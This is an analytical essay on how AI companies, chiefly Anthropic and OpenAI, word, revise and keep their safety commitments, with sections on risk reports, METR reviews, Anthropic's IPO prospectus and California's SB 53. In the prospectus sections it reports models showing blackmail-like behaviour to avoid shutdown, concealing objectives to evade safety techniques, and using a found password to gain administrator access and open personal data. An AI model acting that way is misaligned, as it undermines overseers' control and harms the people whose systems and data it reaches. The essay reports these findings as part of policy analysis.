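Anthropic's own staff encouraged the loose reading of its policy as a binding commitment to pause under certain conditions. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, meaning that it would hold them to their commitments even if they were later tempted to break them. Some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models against state-backed hackers.

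The second version of the policy, from October 2024, contained an exception. If another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards", because it would be adding little to the existing risk. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and argue to the US government for regulation.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (24 February 2026) dropped the promise to pause. According to Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is now willing to reach the thresholds before anyone else unless others explicitly commit to holding back. In place of the pause, the policy contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and regular risk reports with provisions for external review. These mostly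 oblige Anthropic to plan and publish. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

Hubinger had once seen a substantial chance that the policy would force Anthropic to pause, but it never did. On the strict reading, Anthropic broke no commitment, because it had always reserved the right to change the policy and it announced the change openly. Habryka agrees that the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he thinks the company should still answer for breaking a promise. Hubinger has since explained that he was only saying what the policy's limits were, not that they would never change. The strict reading may be fair to the text, but it is an awkward argument from people who had told critics to treat the document as binding.

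Nine months after dropping the rule, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model because its alignment and security were not yet good enough. This reason is close to the condition in the 2023 policy. The delay supports the company's claim that it can act cautiously without a rule, but it also suggests that such a rule was more workable than Anthropic and Habryka supposed, at least for a six-week delay. In April Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused "for an extended period" and gave up something important to do so, but he did not define "extended".

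### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned.

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never kept the promise, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and its total budget never came close to 20%. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

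OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the amount would not grow with later purchases. It promised that computing power to a problem, not to the team working on it. Most people read the pledge more broadly, as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, for that team, from then on. One of Fortune's sources, whom Quartz also quotes, said OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year.

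Suppose that the computers OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. Alignment would get 20 units a year under the first interpretation and 5 under the second, for a four-year total of either 80 units or 20. If OpenAI's capacity doubled every year, even 20 units a year would fall from 20% of capacity in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth.

A share of 1–2% could therefore have met the commitment under the least generous interpretation. Five units, or 5% of OpenAI's July 2023 capacity, would be 2% of its total capacity if that had grown to 2.5 times the July 2023 level, and 1% if it had grown to five times that level. OpenAI could also argue that other teams' work counted, or that it had until July 2027 to deliver because it had set no yearly minimum.

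None of these defences fits the sources' account well. A company that planned to supply most of the computing power later would not usually disband the team it had formed to use it. On any natural reading, OpenAI broke this promise, though proving it would require figures that OpenAI has not published. A number can also make a promise sound more exact than it is. OpenAI gave only the percentage, without the starting amount, the timetable or the definition of alignment work that outsiders needed to judge whether it had kept its word.

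### Stepping aside for a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

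This is a true commitment, with a condition and a probability attached. It can be read loosely as a promise not to race when racing would be dangerous, but read strictly, it requires OpenAI to help another project only if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously, is close to AGI and is ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI judges all four conditions, and would have to find in a competitor's favour on each. If each finding had a 50% chance and was independent of the others, OpenAI would have to step aside about one time in 16.

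The requirement that the other project be ahead is probably the hardest to meet. When the leading companies are a few months apart, several could be close to AGI at once without any being clearly first. OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, so it planned to avoid the position that would trigger the clause.

OpenAI has not invoked the clause, and outsiders can't show that it should have. It is also unclear whether the clause still applies. Not For Private Gain, a campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, says it survived along with the rest of the charter. But OpenAI published new principles in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) concluded from them that the company would no longer step aside. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in August.

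Altman's thinking had also moved away from the clause. That April he wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was "for no one to have the ring". Under the charter, OpenAI would help one trusted project to get there first. A company can reasonably prefer either plan, but it should tell the public which one it is following. (Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns other promises, from the company's founding.)

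### Matching a careless competitor

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, adding that "we may adjust our requirements" if a competitor at the frontier released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was among the critics.

The word "may" makes this a permission rather than a promise, so OpenAI cannot break it. But it weakens every promise in the framework, because each now holds only while OpenAI's competitors act responsibly, and a loose reading would let OpenAI be only as careful as its least careful competitor.

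OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions for adjusting its safeguards in response to another developer. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

The public acknowledgement is the most useful of these conditions, because OpenAI could not quietly relax its safeguards without breaking its own framework, and an announcement gives critics something to attack. The third condition is much easier to meet, because a second dangerous model adds less danger once the first is available, as Anthropic also assumed in the exception it had written six months earlier. Each company can make this argument by pointing to the others. If the most careless developer lowers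 its safeguards, a second may drop to just above that level and a third to just above the second, and each can truthfully report that it added only a little risk and kept stronger safeguards than a competitor.

There is still a case for the clause. Strong safeguards have drawbacks, such as refusing legitimate questions from biologists, and if criminals can get the same answers from another company, OpenAI's customers put up with those drawbacks for little benefit. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss in 2025, it similarly relied in part on comparing the model with open models that other developers had already released.

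### What the small print does

| Statement | What remains open | Who decides | How the company can avoid acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on the frontier | Whether it was a promise at all | Nobody | Deny having made one |
| Anthropic's pause | Whether precautions have kept up with its models | Anthropic | Amend the policy |
| OpenAI's 20% | The yearly amount and what counts as alignment | OpenAI | Wait until July 2027 |
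| OpenAI's charter | Which projects are "value-aligned" and "close" | OpenAI | Find that no project qualifies |
| OpenAI's rival clause | Which safeguards are "comparable" | OpenAI | Invoke the clause |

A condition does less damage than the other devices in the table if the company states it prominently. "If your commitment is conditional on the actions of others, you should say that," Mowshowitz writes. A company that openly offers to pause if three named rivals do gives those rivals a reason to respond. If it offers an unconditional pause and later explains that it was waiting for the others, it gets credit at the start without having told the rivals that the pause depended on them.

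When a promise contains undefined terms, a company can keep it by choosing what those terms mean. Google, for example, promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish a safety report with each significant public release. In March 2025 it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public weeks before publishing a report on it, and explained that the release was experimental.

The right to amend is the most powerful of the three, because it lets a company release itself from a promise without relying on a condition or a vague word. The remaining constraint is embarrassment from headlines such as The Wall Street Journal's on version 3.0, "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments". A company will keep an awkward rule for as long as such headlines would harm it more than the rule does.

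### Should a company be able to change its mind?

Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, when nobody had tested the precautions it described on models anything like those of 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company after it made the commitments and argued for dropping them, thinks companies don't yet know enough to choose binding rules well. If they bind themselves anyway, they may have to follow a rule that no longer makes sense. Even Anthropic's critics mostly accept this. Mowshowitz found essentially nobody who wanted the company to pause only because it had once said it would.

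The old policy had also done some good. According to Mowshowitz, it led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and California and New York to put the idea of such frameworks into law. Its thresholds were less successful. Rules that took effect at a certain level of danger were hard to apply because researchers could not agree on how dangerous a given model was, especially in biology.

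The case against revisable policies is that safety promises are meant to hold when keeping them becomes expensive, which is also when companies will most want to revise them. In the meantime, people rely on these policies. People took jobs at Anthropic, recommended it to friends or softened their criticism because they thought it would stop at a certain point, and they can't undo those years if the policy changes.

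One way to tell good revisions of a commitment from bad ones is whether the company has learned something about the danger or only about how hard the commitment is to keep. OpenAI's 2025 framework may be an example of the first kind. OpenAI stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation and now tracks three other dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Fortune mentions research by Cornell and MIT in which chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories, so a persuasive model is not always harmful. Anthropic's revision was of the second kind. It dropped its commitment to pause because its rivals had not stopped and governments had not made them, not because it found its models safer than it had feared in 2023. The 2024 version of its policy shows that it had already considered that its rivals might not stop.

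Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the company "misjudged what the environment would look like". This discovery bears on whether pausing alone would help, but it would justify adding a condition to the promise more easily than removing it.

Companies could tighten their rules at once but loosen them only after, say, six months' notice, or with an outside body's consent. This would leave room for new knowledge while making it harder to drop a rule as soon as it became inconvenient. Anthropic has done nothing like this. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 between February and July 2026, so anyone who relies on it has to keep rereading it.

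In October, Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, raised a related complaint about Anthropic's frontier compliance framework, which is separate from its scaling policy. He objected that the framework is weaker than the policy and puts no binding limits on how the company uses its models internally. Amodei defended both the framework and the changes to the scaling policy as necessary for flexibility. He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including unusually strict filters against biological misuse and its support for California's SB 53. The list is good evidence that Anthropic makes sacrifices, but people can't use it to predict which ones the company will make next, as a commitment is meant to let them do.

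### Scoring the White House promises

Individual disputes attract attention because something went wrong, so they may be misleading about how often companies keep their promises. Several groups have instead tried to score whole sets of promises.

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, seven of them in July and eight in September. The companies undertook to make sure products were safe before releasing them, to protect their systems, and to earn the public's trust, until regulations on the same issues came into force. (The White House accord of 2026 is a separate set of promises.)

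*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on these commitments. By then Apple had also signed, bringing the total to 16 companies. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 scored zero.

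Two companies could sign what looked like the same list of commitments and have different obligations, because the definition of which models were covered changed. In July the companies promised to apply the commitments to models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier. Read literally, this meant that a company that never led the field had promised nothing. By September the White House had changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model, so a small developer could fall under the commitments by improving on that model.

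A score based on disclosure can be too low or too high. Suppose one company takes all ten of the precautions it promised but publicly describes only three, while another describes nine but takes only four. Scorers who rely on public documents would give the first company 30% and the second 90%. The zeros for protecting model weights are especially hard to interpret, because a company has good reasons to keep the details of its security private. Some of the 11 companies probably had decent security and did not disclose it. Others may have had very little, and we can't tell from the public evidence which companies these were.

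Low scores still count against the companies on the third group of promises, which was about earning trust. A company can hardly earn trust with precautions that nobody outside knows about. It could at least let an auditor check them and publish the auditor's conclusion.

### Grades from the Future of Life Institute, and the promises made in Seoul

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies in several areas of safety and security. The institute collects evidence on each company, and a panel of independent reviewers assigns the grades. In July 2026 Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta came fourth, and xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. On the institute's scale an A is worth 4 points and a C is worth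 2, so the top three companies scored at or just above the middle.

OpenAI came first in Wang and colleagues' ranking but not in the institute's. The studies are a year apart and measure different things. A company can disclose most of what it promised in 2023 and still seem badly prepared for the models of 2026 to a panel of experts. The institute also has its own position, since it organised the 2023 letter in favour of a pause. Its reviewers' grades depend more on judgement than checklist scores do, and readers who think the danger is small will find them harsh.

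The reviewers reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. Anyone can check this by comparing old documents with new ones, so it depends less on judgment than the reviewers' other findings. Anthropic's revision got most of the headlines, perhaps because the company had made the clearest promise and announced the change. Counting only broken promises would be too kind to companies that made few.

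At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 stating what level of risk they considered intolerable. Four more companies joined later. It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework, and by METR's count 12 of the 20 had done so by the end of 2025. xAI had only a draft ready in February 2025, said it would finish within three months and took until August.

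The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. In 2026 Anthropic, one of the signatories, withdrew its own very similar commitment to pause. Because each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them, Anthropic can argue that it is still keeping the signatories' promise. On a tracker that counts published frameworks, a company that had written one would get full marks whether or not it would ever stop developing or deploying a model.

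### Was Anthropic right that the risk was low?

Companies also give assurances about facts, which can be false even if the company means well. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* covering its models from February to July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low". Its previous report had rated this risk "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

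Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on several claims. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could hide, that the expected harm from the misalignment it knew about was low, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. It also argued that it would probably stop much of the harm if it was wrong about some of this. One limitation it listed was that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

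Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

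Their reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement itself. A model that is safe because it is well trained will probably still be safe when it is more capable, but one that is safe only because its abilities are limited should be checked again soon. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so an assurance about July's models is little evidence about those of the following spring.

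Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR's staff got the wider access that Anthropic announced in October, so they could test the reasoning but not most of the facts behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions in response to its comments. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

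METR had reached a similar verdict on another of Anthropic's assurances in the spring. In February Anthropic had rated the risk from AI automating research and development as very low. METR (2026) agreed with the rating but not with the argument for it, which relied on a small survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model, with one missing answer counted as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but that it was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field.

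METR reviewed the subject again in November, with much better access, and was a little less reassuring. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had changed that threshold since its February report, so a reader comparing the two reports would need to check which threshold each one used.

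Anthropic can also be wrong about its own safeguards without knowing it. In the August report, it disclosed that one of its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse had had a gap for eleven months before anyone noticed. It retroactively raised its rating of that risk, which meant its earlier assurance had been too favourable. Jurkovic and colleagues had a similar concern about misalignment. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected the risk if it had been higher than the company thought.

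## Do companies tell investors the same as the public?

A company that misleads people who buy its shares may have to cover their losses, whereas an overly optimistic risk report may only embarrass it. Anthropic took on that liability in 2026, when it went public. It confidentially sent a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, on 1 June and published one on 26 October. Its shares began trading on 19 November, in an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. While Amodei was writing essays for the public about AI's dangers, his company also had to describe them to investors.

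### Why risk factors are long and dull

To sell shares to the American public for the first time, a company files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Most of it is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances and the people who control it. The prospectus includes a section on risk factors, which must explain what makes the shares risky. The SEC asks for material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would think important, and discourages companies from listing risks that any business faces. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

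Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares can sue for their losses if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they checked the document with reasonable care. Anthropic had 22 such banks, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company, its directors and the banks all have a reason to add warnings and hardly any reason to remove them, since nobody sues a company for warning of a disaster that doesn't happen.

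Risk factors are often boilerplate because lawyers reuse wording that has held up in earlier lawsuits. Investors can't tell from a list of everything that could go wrong which of those things the company expects. In 2020 the SEC tried to discourage long lists by requiring any company with more than 15 pages of risk factors to add a short summary.

But liability also encourages candour, because courts are hard on companies that describe something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2018 Google found that a software fault had exposed users' data on its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 an appeals court let shareholders sue over this, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. Anthropic's lawyers seem to have had such cases in mind when they wrote that the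 company's safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", a phrase quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

Risk factors fill about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Quantinuum, founded in 2021, is the fairer comparison because Meta went public in 2012, as Facebook. Anthropic's section is 38% longer than Quantinuum's. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common. The length alone is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic is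 unusually worried, though the contents of the list are more unusual.

### "Concerns have been raised"

In September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the possible end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and wondered how the lawyers would handle it. The website The State of AI argued that if Anthropic played down the danger in its prospectus, its own head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, would be on record contradicting it. It added that the law on risk factors assumes the worst outcome is financial, so competent lawyers could call extinction either the most material risk ever filed or a category error.

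The argument for treating extinction risk as material is that American courts judge an uncertain event by both its probability and its size. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in June, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), so a 10% chance of losing all of it is an expected loss of nearly $100 billion. The argument against is that extinction would ruin every investment equally, so an investor couldn't avoid the loss by buying shares in another company.

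Anthropic included existential risk. ABC News quotes it as writing that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", regulators and others that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers did not use appropriate safeguards. Taken literally, Anthropic asserted only that some people are worried, which would be true even if the company thought they were wrong. The wording also covers Hubinger's concerns, because he is one of the people "within our organization". Anthropic gave no probability in the sentence, although Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

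Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and "only in the passive voice". Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it plays down the danger "quite a lot". A more innocent explanation is that reporting other people's concerns is legally safer for a company than expressing its own. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that investors can sue over an opinion in a registration statement if the company left out facts about the basis for that opinion and the omission makes it misleading.

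Despite that caution, Anthropic gave its own opinion of AI's benefits, writing that "we believe" abundant AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy". It could have said "we believe" about the danger too, so Mowshowitz is right about the extinction sentence. He is less clearly right about the warnings on autonomous systems, because Anthropic wrote in its own name that "there is a risk" that they could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". The extinction sentence also depends on appropriate safeguards, and Anthropic conceded that its existing ones against misuse and misbehaviour "are incomplete".

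### Misaligned models inside the company

Anthropic was more direct about its internal use of AI. Nolan quotes it telling investors that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It warned that, if misaligned, those models "could undermine that work" or plant weaknesses in the training of later models. It added that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Mills reports a further warning that models may soon do so much work on their own that human reviewers can't keep up.

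Anthropic also reported that its models had already shown behaviour resembling blackmail, including attempts to avoid being shut down. Four models had got into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, the model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

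Ten weeks earlier, in its August risk report, Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. In the October prospectus, its lawyers listed ways in which its models might not be safe enough. The two documents don't contradict each other, because the August rating covered models up to July and the prospectus is largely about what may happen in the future. But the prospectus gives a more worrying account of this risk than the August report does, so Anthropic did not play down every danger to investors.

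### A disaster too big to insure

Anthropic warned that a catastrophic incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. The swarm of AI agents in Amodei's September essay might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and Anthropic had about $131 billion in hand before the offering, according to Mowshowitz. Its shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, so the victims or their governments would have to bear any damages beyond what the company and its insurers could pay.

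Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus treats harms of this kind only as possible costs to Anthropic. He wants the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harm its products could do to everyone else. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects, and Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served those interests. Chakravorti thinks its reports so far describe effort more than results.

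Some of his examples of missing harms are unfair to Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the Dutch algorithm that wrongly flagged people for fraud. He is more persuasive about the everyday quality of work done with AI. By his reading, Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentioned that people may lose skills by relying on it. A customer whose staff approve AI-written reports without reading them is at much greater risk from overreliance than from a rogue model. Overreliance is a risk to shareholders too, because that customer may eventually decide that the subscription isn't worth the money.

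### What its safety positions might cost

Anthropic told investors that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Some of this had already happened. In February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, after it refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but that a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warned that it could lose customers over the dispute however the litigation ends.

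Sacks, who accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, might reply that the company's positions could be strategic even if they are expensive. Its risk factors don't rule this out, because companies list only costs there. Anthropic had no reason to explain in them how the same positions help it recruit staff or win cautious customers, so investors can't tell from them whether its principles lose money overall.

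Chakravorti notes that Anthropic listed its own public statements about AI's risks among the dangers it warned of, because they "may be used against us in litigation". Anthropic's lawyers evidently expect those statements to be at least partly a legal burden, as well as a defence against blame.

### Slowing alone and closing the loop

Anthropic told investors that it might delay, restrict or never release a model if tests showed that more work was needed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company warned such decisions could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships. According to Mills, Anthropic also admitted that capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

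On pacing, Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would let in embedded evaluators on its own but would do the rest only if the whole industry did. This matches Amodei's September plan. But in November, five weeks after the filing, Anthropic announced its training delay and its pause on releases without waiting for rivals to do the same. Mowshowitz had also written that the company was understating its willingness "to pay real costs for safety", and these measures support him.

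Shareholders who disliked the delay could do little about it. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust can elect most of the board. A buyer who felt misled would have to show that Anthropic had left something material out of the final prospectus, which would depend on when it decided on the delay. The buyer would also have to show a loss, but the shares rose on the day of the announcement.

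The widest gap between what Anthropic told investors and what Amodei told the public concerns automated AI research. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan, and he says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In his November essay, Amodei asked for a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The two positions can be reconciled, because a law that bound every company would also stop the rivals, and a model can do a lot of research before it builds its successor without human help. But anyone who bought shares because they expected Anthropic to close the loop has a financial reason to oppose the law Amodei wants.

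Anthropic updated its prospectus on this subject within a week. Rijo reports that the amendment, dated 2 November, added that the company "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Amodei had written in a September essay that AI had been advancing drastically faster. The prospectus wording is more hedged, but unlike the essay, it concerns a specific threshold in the company's policy. It is both a warning and a selling point, since investors in an AI company generally like to hear that its progress is about to speed up.

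### What liability can confirm

Anthropic repeated its warnings in a document for investors, where false statements carry legal risk. This is good evidence for its factual claims, but much weaker evidence that it means its warning about extinction. The company would have been taking a foolish risk by telling investors that its models had behaved in a way resembling blackmail, or that they wrote much of its code, if either claim were false. But the law punishes companies for warning too little and hardly ever for warning too much, so an insincere company with 22 banks worried about liability and an employee like Hubinger would have included the same sentence about extinction.

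The filing counts against the theory that talk of doom is mainly advertising. Bloomberg pointed out in June that Anthropic had raised the idea of a slowdown only days after submitting its confidential draft, and that critics had long accused it of "doom marketing". A prospectus is the main document a company uses to sell its shares. If Anthropic thought fear of extinction made people want to invest, it probably would not have mentioned the risk only briefly and attributed it to unnamed people with concerns. It might still think fear appeals to customers or recruits.

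A risk factor also commits the company to nothing. Anthropic told investors that it *may* withhold a model, so it would break no promise if it never withheld another, and it could say it had warned them if it withheld every model from now on. Its lawyers wrote the sentence to protect the company in both cases. Readers can learn from the prospectus that Anthropic has kept open the option of slowing down and expects slowing to be costly, but not whether it will slow down.

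### SpaceX, OpenAI, Alphabet and Microsoft

SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June and raised $75 billion. Mills writes that Anthropic is the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in its risk factors. If she is right, SpaceX did not give its investors a warning that extreme, even though its chief executive, Elon Musk, had signed the 2023 pause letter.

Alphabet and Microsoft have been public for decades, so they describe their risks in annual reports. In its report for 2023, Alphabet warned that its AI tools could have unintended effects on human rights, privacy and employment, which might lead to lawsuits and damage its brand. In its report for the year to June 2024, Microsoft warned that AI systems might be trained on flawed data and produce offensive, illegal or otherwise harmful content. Both companies told investors about the risk of bad output well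 before Satya Nadella wanted to move past the argument about slop. Neither company warned of human extinction in these reports, although senior figures at both had signed the 2023 statement on that risk.

These companies' silence may be excusable. AI was a smaller part of their business than it is of Anthropic's, and the signatories may not have been speaking for their employers. Companies also face less legal risk over an annual report than over the prospectus for a first sale of shares. Investors who sue over an annual report usually have to prove that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless about it, and a 1995 law protects forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, except in a first sale of shares. But the same rule on material risks applies to every company. If a 10% chance of catastrophe belongs in Anthropic's prospectus, a company building similar models needs a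 reason to leave it out, such as believing that the chance is far lower.

OpenAI has filed confidentially to go public, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects the offering in 2027. OpenAI will have to publish its prospectus at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. If it is serious about Altman and Brockman's November pledge not to build superintelligence at the cost of human control, it might stop short of building its most valuable product. That possibility is a material risk to shareholders, and OpenAI should disclose it in the prospectus.

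## When does the law hold a company to its words?

Companies make most of the disputed statements in essays, policies and posts on X rather than in prospectuses, and breaking a promise made there usually has no legal consequence. A contract requires an exchange, and when OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to alignment, the public gave nothing in return. American courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise when someone reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. But that person has to prove what the promise was, which would be hard for someone whose reason for joining Anthropic in 2022 was a conversation about the frontier.

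A company's public statement has legal force only if a separate rule applies to it, such as the rules against deceptive advertising and misleading investors. In 2026, companies' statements about the pace and danger of AI also raised issues under antitrust law, charity law and new state laws on frontier AI. That year, six companies signed further promises at the White House.

### California's ban on misleading statements

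The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about the catastrophic risk that their frontier models pose, or about how they manage that risk. It defines frontier developers as those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, comply with it, and not mislead anyone about their compliance. The governor signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

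A company that ignored its own safety framework used to risk only embarrassment, but under California's SB 53 it now breaks the law. The company still writes the framework, though, and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, SB 53 was already in force, but it did not prevent Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Extinction would easily meet the threshold, but mass unemployment and poor writing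 would not.

The ban does not apply to a statement that was "made in good faith and was ...". The statement must meet both conditions. A company that sincerely believed its model was safe but had never tested it would meet the good-faith condition but probably not the reasonableness one. The eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's misuse classifiers is a harder case. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, which suggests good faith, but a court might still ask whether a reasonable developer would have checked sooner.

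No court has yet interpreted the ban. The table gives a plausible reading of how it would apply to some statements discussed earlier.

| Statement | Does the ban cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models as "low" | Yes | It is a claim about catastrophic risk, though METR's agreement would help show that it was reasonable |
| Anthropic's April claim that Mythos Preview was dangerous without safeguards | Probably | An exaggerated danger can mislead people as much as a hidden one |
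| Hubinger's estimate that the chance of AI killing everyone is above 10% | Probably not | He gave his own opinion, and the ban applies to developers |
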